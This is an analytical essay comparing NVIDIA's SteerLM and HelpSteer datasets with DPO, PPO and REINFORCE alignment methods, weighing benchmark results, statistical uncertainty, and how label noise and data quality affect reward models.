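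In the first tests, GPT-4 scored answers to 80 questions. A 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model got 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's score, and a SteerLM model built on Llama 2 13B got 102.6%. An existing model based on LLaMA 30B and trained with reinforcement learning got 94.2%. These results show that SteerLM could produce a competitive assistant in 2023, but they are weak evidence of how it compares with reinforcement learning, because the models had different starting points and training data.

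### SteerLM 2.0 and Bayes' rule

SteerLM has an obvious gap. The policy learns to imitate responses that carry a label of 4, but nothing in training checks whether the responses it writes on request for a 4 would earn one. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues introduced SteerLM 2.0 to close this gap. They began by working out how often an ideal model should write each response, given the ratings requested. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

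P(y | a, x) = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) / Σ P(a | x, y′) × P(y′ | x)

P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes response y to prompt x, and P(a | x, y) is the probability that this response receives the ratings a. The denominator sums over all possible responses y′ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B. The ordinary model writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Response A has a 0.1 chance of earning the top rating, and B has a 0.6 chance.

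- For A, the product is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- For B, the product is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- The products add up to 0.20, so the target probabilities are 0.08/0.20 = 0.4 for A and 0.12/0.20 = 0.6 for B.

A model asked for the top rating should therefore write B three times as often as before. It should still write A fairly often, because A was much more likely to begin with.

NVIDIA's predictor outputs a single number rather than a probability for each rating. The team therefore converted each prediction into a probability curve (a Beta distribution) whose width matched the training data. For example, a predicted helpfulness of 3 becomes a curve around 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, and the area under each part of the curve is the probability of the corresponding rating.

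A real prompt has far too many possible responses to list, so SteerLM 2.0 works with samples. The original SteerLM model writes ten responses to a prompt, and training then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

Σᵢ (wᵢ − bᵢ) × ∇ log Q(yᵢ | a, x)

Here Q is the policy in training, and ∇ log Q is the direction that makes response yᵢ more likely. The weight wᵢ is proportional to the target probability of yᵢ divided by its probability under the sampling model. The weight bᵢ is calculated the same way, but with the policy's current probability in place of the target probability. Each set of weights adds up to 1. Training makes a response more likely if wᵢ is greater than bᵢ, and less likely if it is smaller.

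In the example above, suppose the SteerLM model initially gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and samples each once. Then w is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, while b is 0.5 for both. Training lowers the probability of A and raises that of B until they reach 0.4 and 0.6. The two sets of weights are then equal, so the changes stop. NVIDIA trained the model this way on 20,000 prompts, then repeated the process with responses sampled from the improved model.

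### DPO, PPO and REINFORCE

Reinforcement learning from a reward model aims at a similar target. It raises the reward r while penalising drift away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from. The policy π that strikes the best balance is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the SteerLM 2.0 target with exp(r/β) in place of the chance of earning the desired ratings. The methods therefore differ less in what they aim for than in which responses they train on and how they get there.

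DPO turns the formula around. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives the result, in which the reward depends on how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss removes Z(x), since it is the same for both responses to a prompt. What remains is DPO's loss:

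loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

If β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. DPO takes little compute because the developer needs no reward model and no new responses.

DPO has two weaknesses. The responses it learns from usually come from other models, so training may correct mistakes that the policy would never make. And the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so training can make both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model for Polish, describes a variant called DPO-Positive that adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Iterative DPO addresses the first weakness by having the policy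 write several responses to each prompt. A reward model then picks the best and the worst, which become a new preference pair.

PPO and REINFORCE train on the policy's own responses throughout, making each response more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. Without a baseline, they would reinforce a mediocre answer to an easy prompt more than an excellent answer to a hard one.

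PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. REINFORCE is an older, simpler method from 1992. In its RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) version, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others.

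Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The baseline for the last is the mean of the other three rewards, (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, so its advantage is 6 − 2 = 4. The response with a reward of 3 has a baseline of 3, so its advantage is 0. The responses with rewards of 2 and 1 have advantages of −1.33 and −2.67.

RLOO suits a Bradley-Terry reward model particularly well. The model's scores include an arbitrary shift for each prompt, which RLOO removes exactly by subtracting the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. PPO's value model has to learn the shift, and until it does, the policy receives misleading signals.

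### SteerLM's win on HelpSteer

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B with each method and compared the results with Meta's own chat version of the model.

| Method | Preference data | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Mean length (characters) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | HelpSteer and Open Assistant | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 | 1,536 |
| PPO | HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 | 7,168 |
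| DPO | Open Assistant | 6.98 | 0.502 | 835 | 1,024 |
| DPO | HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 0.502 | 788 | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Meta's private data | 6.86 | 0.528 | 1,351 | Not published |
| SFT only | None | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 | 1,024 |

Twelve volunteers also ranked responses from three of the models without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred SteerLM's responses to Llama 2 Chat's 57.5% of the time and to the PPO model's 62.9% of the time. Three volunteers ranked the responses to each of 80 prompts, giving 240 comparisons for each pair of models. If these were independent, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points. It is probably higher, because volunteers who judge the same responses tend to agree. SteerLM's lead over the PPO model is therefore fairly secure, but its lead over Llama 2 Chat could be due to chance.

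Wang and colleagues stress that SteerLM needed about a fifth of the computation that PPO did. That is a real advantage, but the size of its advantage over DPO is unclear. The DPO models started from the SFT model, which took 1,024 GPU-hours to train, so the 1,024 hours listed for DPO on Open Assistant can't include the SFT training. Including it would bring the total to 2,048 hours, somewhat more than for SteerLM.

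The larger problem is that only the SteerLM model was trained on HelpSteer. The PPO and DPO models were trained on older datasets, so any difference in their results could come from the method, the data or both. NVIDIA could have turned HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings into preference pairs and trained a DPO model on them, as it did for HelpSteer2, but it did not report doing so.

The paper's ablation study comes closest to a fair comparison. When SteerLM used only Open Assistant's labels, it scored 6.90 on MT Bench, against 6.98 for DPO trained on Open Assistant. That gap is too small to be meaningful on 80 questions, and the two models' responses were almost equally long. SteerLM still led on TruthfulQA (0.539 against 0.502).

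Even this comparison is imperfectly matched, in a way that may favour SteerLM. The attribute predictor was trained on HelpSteer as well as Open Assistant, and the paper does not mention training a new one for this run. HelpSteer's ratings may therefore have improved the predicted Open Assistant labels. If so, SteerLM had some help from the newer dataset and still only tied with DPO on MT Bench.

DPO might also have done better with a different learning rate. NVIDIA used 9 × 10⁻⁶ and reports no search for a better value. Seven months later, for HelpSteer2, it searched and chose a rate 45 times lower. The batch size and drift penalty also changed, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that the first DPO models were far from the best the method could produce.

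### HelpSteer2: same ratings, no clear winner

The second comparison is fairer, because every method drew on HelpSteer2's ratings. Wang and colleagues started from Llama 3 70B and first fine-tuned it on Daring Anteater, a new set of 100,000 conversations. They then used the ratings in four ways:

- DPO trained on 7,221 pairs, in which the response with the higher helpfulness rating was the chosen one.
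- Iterative DPO continued from that model. It wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 Daring Anteater prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst by its weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence.
- PPO used the same weighted sum as its reward, on HelpSteer2's prompts.
- SteerLM used the reward model to label Daring Anteater, and SteerLM 2.0 then continued from the resulting model.

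Of the four benchmarks, only AlpacaEval 2.0 is new here. It has 805 mostly simple prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one it wrote itself. The length-controlled version adjusts the win rate for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Daring Anteater | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
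| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta) | 8.16 | 0.618 | 34.4 | 41.1 |

Among NVIDIA's models, SteerLM 2.0 leads on MT Bench, iterative DPO on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, and PPO on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues offer a reason for each lead. For MT Bench, they suggest that the prompts contain several requirements, and that SteerLM 2.0 could learn to satisfy all of them by comparing ten similar responses with small differences. But plain SteerLM, which makes no such comparison, scored 8.17, about two thirds of the way from the SFT score to SteerLM 2.0's.

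Most of these leads are also small enough to be due to chance. PPO beats the SFT model by 0.3 points on AlpacaEval, where each score has a standard error of about 1.4. On Arena Hard, the confidence intervals extend about 2.3 points either way, so those of the best and worst models overlap. On MT Bench, the choice of 80 questions could produce a difference as large as SteerLM 2.0's gain of 0.32 over SFT.

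NVIDIA also used MT Bench to choose which saved version of each model to report, and a single PPO run produced 16 versions. This inflates the results by an unknown amount, as does picking reward models by their RewardBench scores.

The methods differ most clearly on TruthfulQA, where PPO lowered the score from 0.603 to 0.563 and DPO raised it to 0.632. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO made the model worse at multiple-choice questions because HelpSteer2 contains too few of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also trained on HelpSteer2's prompts and improved the score. The test may favour DPO because it measures the probabilities of fixed answers, which DPO adjusts directly, whereas PPO adjusts only what the policy writes.

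The methods also used different training prompts, which makes them harder to compare. PPO trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 prompts, while iterative DPO and SteerLM 2.0 used 20,000 from Daring Anteater. Nothing about PPO required NVIDIA to use the smaller set.

### The fine-tuning set made more difference than the method

NVIDIA built Daring Anteater because Open Assistant's conversations varied in quality and training on them produced a weak model. Mixtral and an earlier aligned version of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model generated about 93% of the new dataset. The rest comes from existing collections of problems in science, mathematics, programming and finance.

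| Fine-tuning set | Method | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | SFT | 6.75 | 0.514 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| Open Assistant | SteerLM | 7.44 | 0.571 | 20.9 | 19.2 |
| Daring Anteater | SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Daring Anteater | SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |

Changing the fine-tuning set raised the MT Bench score by 1.21 points and quadrupled the Arena Hard score. No choice of method on Daring Anteater had nearly as large an effect. Plain fine-tuning on the better set also beat SteerLM on the worse one in all four tests.

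SteerLM helped much more on Open Assistant, where it improved every score, than on Daring Anteater, where only MT Bench rose. This fits how the method works, since labels help most when a dataset mixes good and bad responses that the policy can learn to tell apart. When nearly all the responses are good, most have similar labels, and the policy can learn little from the differences.

This result also helps explain SteerLM's win on HelpSteer. In that experiment, the policy learned from Open Assistant's responses, which vary in quality, and labels are most valuable for such responses.

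Much of what the final Llama 3 models could do therefore came from the larger model that wrote Daring Anteater. NVIDIA acknowledges that this might count as distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. It still considers the comparison with Llama 3 70B Instruct fair, because there is no evidence that Meta didn't do something similar with its own larger model.

### REINFORCE pulls ahead

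For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already aligned, so they no longer used the fine-tuning set. They applied DPO directly to the choices between responses, using the regular, margin and scaled versions of the loss. For PPO and REINFORCE, they used their best reward model, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench.

| Method | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
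|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Regular DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 1,497 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

Leave-one-out REINFORCE with four responses per prompt raised the Arena Hard score by 29 points and the AlpacaEval score by almost 20. Sampling error can't account for gains of this size. All three versions of DPO scored slightly below the starting model on Arena Hard, though the intervals overlap.

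No version of DPO beat PPO or REINFORCE on any of the three tests, though scaled DPO tied with PPO on MT Bench. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on the policy's own responses with a reward model is important. But PPO and REINFORCE had another advantage, because their reward model was trained on the helpfulness ratings as well as the choices, while DPO used only the choices.

In an appendix, the team removed that advantage by training DPO on pairs derived from the original HelpSteer2 ratings, and PPO with a reward model trained on the same ratings.

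| Method, ratings only | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| PPO | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 |

PPO again scores higher than DPO, but only its lead on AlpacaEval is too large to be easily explained by chance. PPO also beat DPO on AlpacaEval in the HelpSteer2 paper, so this advantage has appeared with two starting models. On Arena Hard, both methods left the model clearly below its starting score of 55.7. By this point the starting model was strong enough that training on HelpSteer2's ratings alone could make it worse on difficult prompts.

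REINFORCE's large advantage over PPO is harder to explain, since the two shared a reward model, a set of prompts and a starting model. Wang and colleagues found that REINFORCE reached much higher rewards during training. They suggest that PPO's value model made biased predictions and destabilised the training. The team tried 75 combinations of settings for PPO and only eight for REINFORCE, so a lack of effort on PPO doesn't explain the gap. PPO took 50 node-hours and REINFORCE 64, so computation is not the main reason either. (DPO took 16 and needed no reward model.) But PPO trained on fewer responses, because it sampled one per prompt at each step while REINFORCE sampled four. Testing PPO with four responses per prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the baseline and how much from the extra samples.

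REINFORCE also made responses 27% longer than the starting model's, and Arena Hard's win rate is not corrected for length. But REINFORCE also gained heavily on AlpacaEval, which does correct for length, so longer responses do not fully explain its gains. In one example, the extra text was clearly useful. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", the REINFORCE model spelled out the word letter by letter and counted three. The other models in the test, including GPT-4o, answered two.

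Scores changed much less on tests with checkable answers. More than half of Arena Hard's prompts involve programming, yet the score on HumanEval, which checks whether programs run correctly, rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. General knowledge hardly changed (82.2 to 82.4), and grade-school mathematics slipped slightly (91.6 to 90.9). Training seems to have changed how the model presents and explains its answers much more than how often they are right. Users may well value that, but Arena Hard's rise from 55.7 to 85.0 suggests a much bigger jump in ability than the other tests show.

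None of NVIDIA's three papers compares REINFORCE with SteerLM. The last comparison left out SteerLM, and NVIDIA used leave-one-out REINFORCE again to align its models on HelpSteer3-Preference.

### Do other groups find the same?

Other work mostly supports methods that compare several of the policy's own responses to a prompt. *GRPO-λ* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that RLOO clearly improved on DPO and PPO, especially when the policy could generate more responses.

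Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) ran a more direct test in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same reward model and the same set of about 7,500 prompts from real users. GRPO, a method from the company DeepSeek, is closely related to RLOO. It subtracts the average reward of all the responses to a prompt from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. In the example with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so the best response gets a value of 3 before this division, compared with 4 under RLOO. RLOO's values are larger by the same factor of 4/3 for every response, so before the division both methods give the responses the same relative weights.

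GRPO did best overall. DPO did worse even though Bhaskar and colleagues trained it on pairs that the policy itself had written, which removed the disadvantage of learning from other models' responses. The experiment did not use HelpSteer's data, but it supports the view that NVIDIA's REINFORCE result was not specific to one dataset.

It also showed similarly uneven gains across types of test. For the four models that answered without reasoning first, GRPO raised the average of three chat benchmarks by 15 to 25 points over the fine-tuned starting point. Scores on a broad knowledge test rose by 1.5 to 7.6 points, while changes on IFBench, which tests instruction following, ranged from a 2.4-point loss to a 2.1-point gain. Letting the models reason before answering added another 3 to 8 points on the chat benchmarks, so the algorithm is only one of several decisions that matter at this stage.

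The Bielik team, by contrast, trained a Polish reward model and used it with PPO, but saw no improvement over DPO and settled on DPO-Positive. The cause could be a weak reward model or PPO's sensitivity to its settings, which NVIDIA also ran into. DPO is cheaper and easier to tune, which may matter more to a small team than the gains NVIDIA got from reinforcement learning.

There is less outside evidence on SteerLM. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) compared it with DPO on conversations from HH-RLHF. SteerLM's policy moved far from the SFT model, which assigned very low probability to its text, while DPO's policy stayed close. But in NVIDIA's HelpSteer experiment, SteerLM's responses were more predictable under a base Llama 2 model than those of any other method. The two studies measured predictability with different models, and the 2024 paper's version of SteerLM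 used different feedback and training responses from NVIDIA's. The conflict may therefore come from the implementation rather than the method.

SteerLM is still used to control a model's responses. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which studies how to make responses follow a chosen concept, includes a SteerLM-style model as a baseline. The team fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations, each with a list of attributes and their levels before the question.

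## Can a small, carefully rated dataset beat a larger one?

NVIDIA showed with HelpSteer2 that a small dataset can produce a better reward model than one more than ten times its size. It is less clear that careful rating was the reason, because HelpSteer2 also had stronger responses and different prompts. A rough calculation also suggests that random rating mistakes in the larger dataset can't explain the whole gap between the two reward models.

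### Four datasets, one language model

Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 70B on HelpSteer2 and, for comparison, on three other open datasets. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, HH-RLHF has about 161,000, and the original HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated responses.

| Training data | RewardBench | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
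| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| None (Llama 3 70B Instruct as judge) | 76.0 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |

The overall gaps are far too large to be due to chance. HelpSteer2's advantage is greatest on Chat-Hard, where guessing would score 50 and the model scored below 60 when trained on any of the other three datasets. Chat-Hard matters most to a developer whose model is already good.

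In the last row, Meta's aligned Llama model, used as a judge with no reward-model training, scored higher overall than the models trained on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. A developer with either of those datasets would have done better on this test by using Llama to compare the responses than by training a reward model on the data.

HelpSteer2 also worked well with a larger model. When Wang and colleagues used it to train NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, the score rose to 92.0, the highest on RewardBench in June 2024. ArmoRM scored 90.8 on the same benchmark.

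HelpSteer2 did not help everywhere, however. On the ordinary Chat category, its 70-billion-parameter model tied for last with Open Assistant's.

### What else was different

Three months after HelpSteer2 appeared, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) noted that nobody was yet measuring and comparing preference datasets. It proposed examining a dataset's scale, label noise and information content separately. NVIDIA's four datasets differ in all three.

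Comparing HelpSteer with HelpSteer2 is the most informative, because NVIDIA used the same five attributes, supplier of raters and training method for both. At least three people rated each response in HelpSteer2, compared with one in HelpSteer. But HelpSteer2's responses also came from more models, most of them newer. The responses were better on average and varied more in helpfulness. HelpSteer2's prompts were mostly short messages from real conversations with ChatGPT, whereas HelpSteer's often included a document to summarise or search.

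The scores suggest that these changes mattered. HelpSteer's reward model scored higher on Chat than HelpSteer2's, and its Chat-Hard score was the highest of the three models not trained on HelpSteer2, but it barely beat guessing on safety and reasoning. If poor rating were HelpSteer's main problem, its model should have done badly in every category. A dataset made up largely of summaries, rewrites and questions about supplied documents may not contain what a model needs to judge a proof or a dangerous request.

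Wang and colleagues offer another explanation besides data quality, arguing that five ratings give a reward model more information than a choice between two responses. That could help explain the lead over HH-RLHF, which contains only choices, but HelpSteer has the same five ratings and came last. When NVIDIA later collected ratings and choices for the same responses, the two formats produced almost equally accurate reward models.

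The training settings may also have favoured HelpSteer2. NVIDIA tried five learning rates for the HelpSteer2 model, then reused that model's settings for the other three datasets. Tuning the settings for each dataset might have raised the other scores, though probably not by ten points.

These differences leave the effect of careful rating unknown. A direct test would keep HelpSteer2's prompts and responses but replace each averaged rating with a single rating picked at random. The individual ratings are public, so the test would need no new raters.

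### Small in pairs, large in labour

HelpSteer2 contains few response pairs but many ratings. It keeps three ratings for each of 21,362 responses, or about 64,000 in total, and each rating consists of five scores. NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded roughly half of the annotations they collected, so raters must have produced around 128,000.

This is about three times the number behind HelpSteer and close to the number of choices in HH-RLHF. Scoring a response on five attributes also takes more work than picking the better of two. NVIDIA therefore showed that a similar or larger amount of human effort, concentrated on fewer and better responses, can produce a much better reward model, not that a developer can manage with less effort.

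### Did NVIDIA match Llama 3 with 1% of the data?

Wang and colleagues' second argument for small datasets is a comparison with Meta, which reported using 10 million samples to turn the base version of Llama 3 into the Instruct version. NVIDIA started from the same base model and used about 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs and 100,000 fine-tuning conversations, roughly 1% as much data. On each of four benchmarks, at least one of NVIDIA's models matched or beat Meta's Instruct version.

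No single NVIDIA model beat Meta's model on all four tests. SteerLM 2.0 was ahead on MT Bench but behind on the other three. Iterative DPO was ahead on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, slightly behind on MT Bench and five points behind on AlpacaEval. Picking the best of NVIDIA's six aligned models separately for each test favors NVIDIA, because Meta had only one model in the comparison.

HelpSteer2 also contributed little to matching Llama 3 Instruct. Before any training on preference data, NVIDIA's fine-tuned model was already within 1.6 points of it on both AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, differences small enough to be due to chance. When Open Assistant's conversations were used for fine-tuning instead, SteerLM with the same reward model reached less than half of Llama 3 Instruct's Arena Hard score, so ten thousand carefully rated pairs did not make up for weak fine-tuning data.

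The 1% figure also excludes the data used to align the models that generated most of the fine-tuning conversations. A developer without access to such models could not reproduce the method with 110,000 samples.

The four benchmarks also don't test everything a model may have learned from Meta's 10 million samples. To find out how much of that data was unnecessary, researchers would have to train on a small part of it and compare the results. NVIDIA's experiment does show that a developer with good models to write the fine-tuning data can build a competitive chat model without collecting millions of human judgements.

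### Earlier evidence from fine-tuning

The idea that a little good data is enough was already popular, mainly because of a 2023 experiment on supervised fine-tuning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully selected prompt-response pairs, with no preference data. Human judges rated the model's responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

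The team then varied the data for a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, using ChatGPT to grade its responses from 1 to 6. Each change tested a different property:

- **Quality:** filtering 2,000 answers from the question site Stack Exchange for quality raised the grade by about half a point.
- **Diversity:** those varied questions and answers also did better than an equal number of well-written articles from wikiHow, whose prompts were all "how to" questions.
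- **Quantity:** increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 brought no improvement.

Meta reached a similar conclusion with Llama 2. It found that a limited set of high-quality examples worked better than millions from public datasets. It stopped collecting the high-quality examples once it had 27,540.

Later results suggest that a thousand examples can be enough to bring out what a model can already do, but that teaching it something new takes more. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a strong 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems, and using all 59,000 solutions in their pool gave little further gain. But in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that performance on mathematics, coding and other tasks kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples.

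These findings may not apply to preference data. A fine-tuning example contains a whole response, so it demonstrates tone, structure and level of detail, whereas a choice between two responses conveys at most one bit of information. A reward model also has to score whatever the policy writes, including strange responses the policy learns to write because they score well, while a fine-tuned model only has to produce one good response to a prompt.

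For Llama 2, Meta capped the fine-tuning set at 27,540 examples but gathered more than a million preference comparisons.

### What happens when only the labels get worse

Researchers can isolate the effect of rating quality by keeping the prompts and responses fixed and deliberately making some labels wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this at Google in five steps:

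1. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human choices and treated its scores as the truth.
2. A much smaller model, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. The prompts asked for summaries of Reddit posts or for replies in a conversation.
3. The large reward model labelled the better response in each pair, and the team made between 5% and 50% of these labels wrong.
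4. They trained the small model on the pairs with DPO, repeating each experiment five to ten times.
5. The large reward model then judged how often the trained model's responses beat those of the original small model.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with win rates above 50%, but it made the model worse when half the labels were wrong.

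A simple calculation helps explain why the damage accelerates. Suppose 100 pairs each contain a detailed answer and a vague one, and the detailed one is always better. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the detailed answers win 90 to 10, a lead of 80. If 40% are wrong, the lead is only 20. In general, a share η of random errors shrinks the lead by a factor of 1 − 2η. When each pair is only weak evidence about what makes a response good, the number of pairs needed to detect the pattern grows with the square of that factor:

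noisy pairs needed ≈ clean pairs / (1 − 2η)²

| Wrong labels | Pairs needed to match 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15,600 |
| 20% | 27,800 |
| 30% | 62,500 |
| 40% | 250,000 |
| 45% | 1,000,000 |

As a rough estimate, cutting rating errors from 20% to 10% helps a little less than doubling the dataset, while cutting them from 40% to 30% helps as much as quadrupling it. Careful rating therefore helps most when raters start out close to guessing.

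Gao and colleagues collected earlier estimates of the noise in real preference data, and most fall between 20% and 40%. For example, 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' judgements on MT Bench differed from the reference judgements. Within the 20% to 40% range, the benefit of better labels varies widely.

### Could wrong labels explain HH-RLHF's low score?

The same formula provides a rough check on NVIDIA's comparison. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the people who labelled HH-RLHF. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, about 25% of the labels are wrong. The dataset's 161,000 pairs would then be equivalent to about 42,000 correctly labelled ones, four times as many as HelpSteer2 has.

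Under the harsher assumption that the researchers were always right, 37% of the labels would be wrong and HH-RLHF would be worth about 11,000 clean pairs. Even if every HelpSteer2 rating were perfect, random errors in HH-RLHF would at worst bring the two datasets level, not put HH-RLHF 15 points behind. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the responses and prompts, or from errors that are not random.

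Wu also swapped labels in HH-RLHF and trained two small Bradley-Terry reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the main analysis. The smaller model stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% swapped, and fell to chance only when half the labels were swapped.

The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved with 16% of labels swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. Wu takes this as a sign of serious damage that is not visible in accuracy. But Bradley-Terry training should shrink the gaps anyway, because mixed labels justify less confidence. The 1 − 2η factor predicts that small gaps will halve with 25% of labels swapped, which is between Wu's two figures. If all of a model's gaps halve, it still ranks the responses in the same order.

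In other results, the ranking itself did change. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model ranked 11% of pairs in the opposite order from the clean model, though retraining a model would probably change some rankings anyway. Wu also used reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses. As the share of swapped labels grew, the chosen responses' advantage over a random choice shrank, as measured by the clean model's scores. The corrupted models' own scores for their choices still kept rising.

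Studies of this kind add errors to labels that people have already assigned, so the "0% noise" version still contains the original mistakes. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests several training methods on HH-RLHF and other datasets with 0, 20 and 40% of the labels flipped. If a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels were originally wrong, the true error rates on that dataset would be 25, 35 and 45%. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a reward model's preferences as correct, but their results measure only how well the policy learns those preferences.

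### Better responses can make better labels

Sun and colleagues found that classifiers withstand wrong labels better than Bradley-Terry models in simulations that kept the number of labels at 40,000. In a separate series, they held the simulated rater's reliability constant and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. They repeated the label-quality test with prompts from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 rated. These tests don't measure the value of NVIDIA's human ratings, because the labels again came from a reward model.

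Their mathematical analysis is more directly relevant to HelpSteer2. They assume that a rater is more likely to choose correctly when the two responses differ more in quality. In their example, a rater picks the better response 67.5% of the time. Doubling either the rater's discernment or the spread in quality among the responses raises this to 77.8%.

The accuracy of labels therefore depends on which responses are compared as well as on who rates them. HelpSteer2 drew on more varied sources than HelpSteer, and its helpfulness ratings had a standard deviation of 1.27, compared with 0.98. If the spread within pairs grew by the same proportion, the same rater in Sun and colleagues' example would be right about 71% of the time instead of 67.5%.

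### When throwing data away helps

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a smaller, cleaner dataset could beat the full one. They kept only pairs with a clear gap between the large reward model's scores for the two responses, and did not replace the pairs they removed. NVIDIA instead filtered HelpSteer2 by how much raters disagreed about each response.

Filtering did not help when the team flipped labels completely at random, because clear and close pairs then contained the same share of errors. In two more realistic versions, the simulated rater made more mistakes on close pairs. Filtering then improved the policy at every noise level, even with a threshold that removed more than half of the pairs. An extreme threshold left too little data and made the policy worse.

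This is the best controlled evidence here that a smaller dataset can beat a larger one because its labels are more accurate. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because Gao and colleagues identified the close pairs with the same reward model that defined the correct labels. A developer who relies on human raters can't check the correct labels directly. However, comparing several raters' labels can expose a random mistake on an easy pair, which Gao and colleagues' filter could not.

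### Errors that don't cancel out

Labeling mistakes in real data are rarely random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, so wrong labels cluster there. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as the same number of random ones. Wu's results seem to conflict with this, because swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed the reward model's signal, while doing the same to the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

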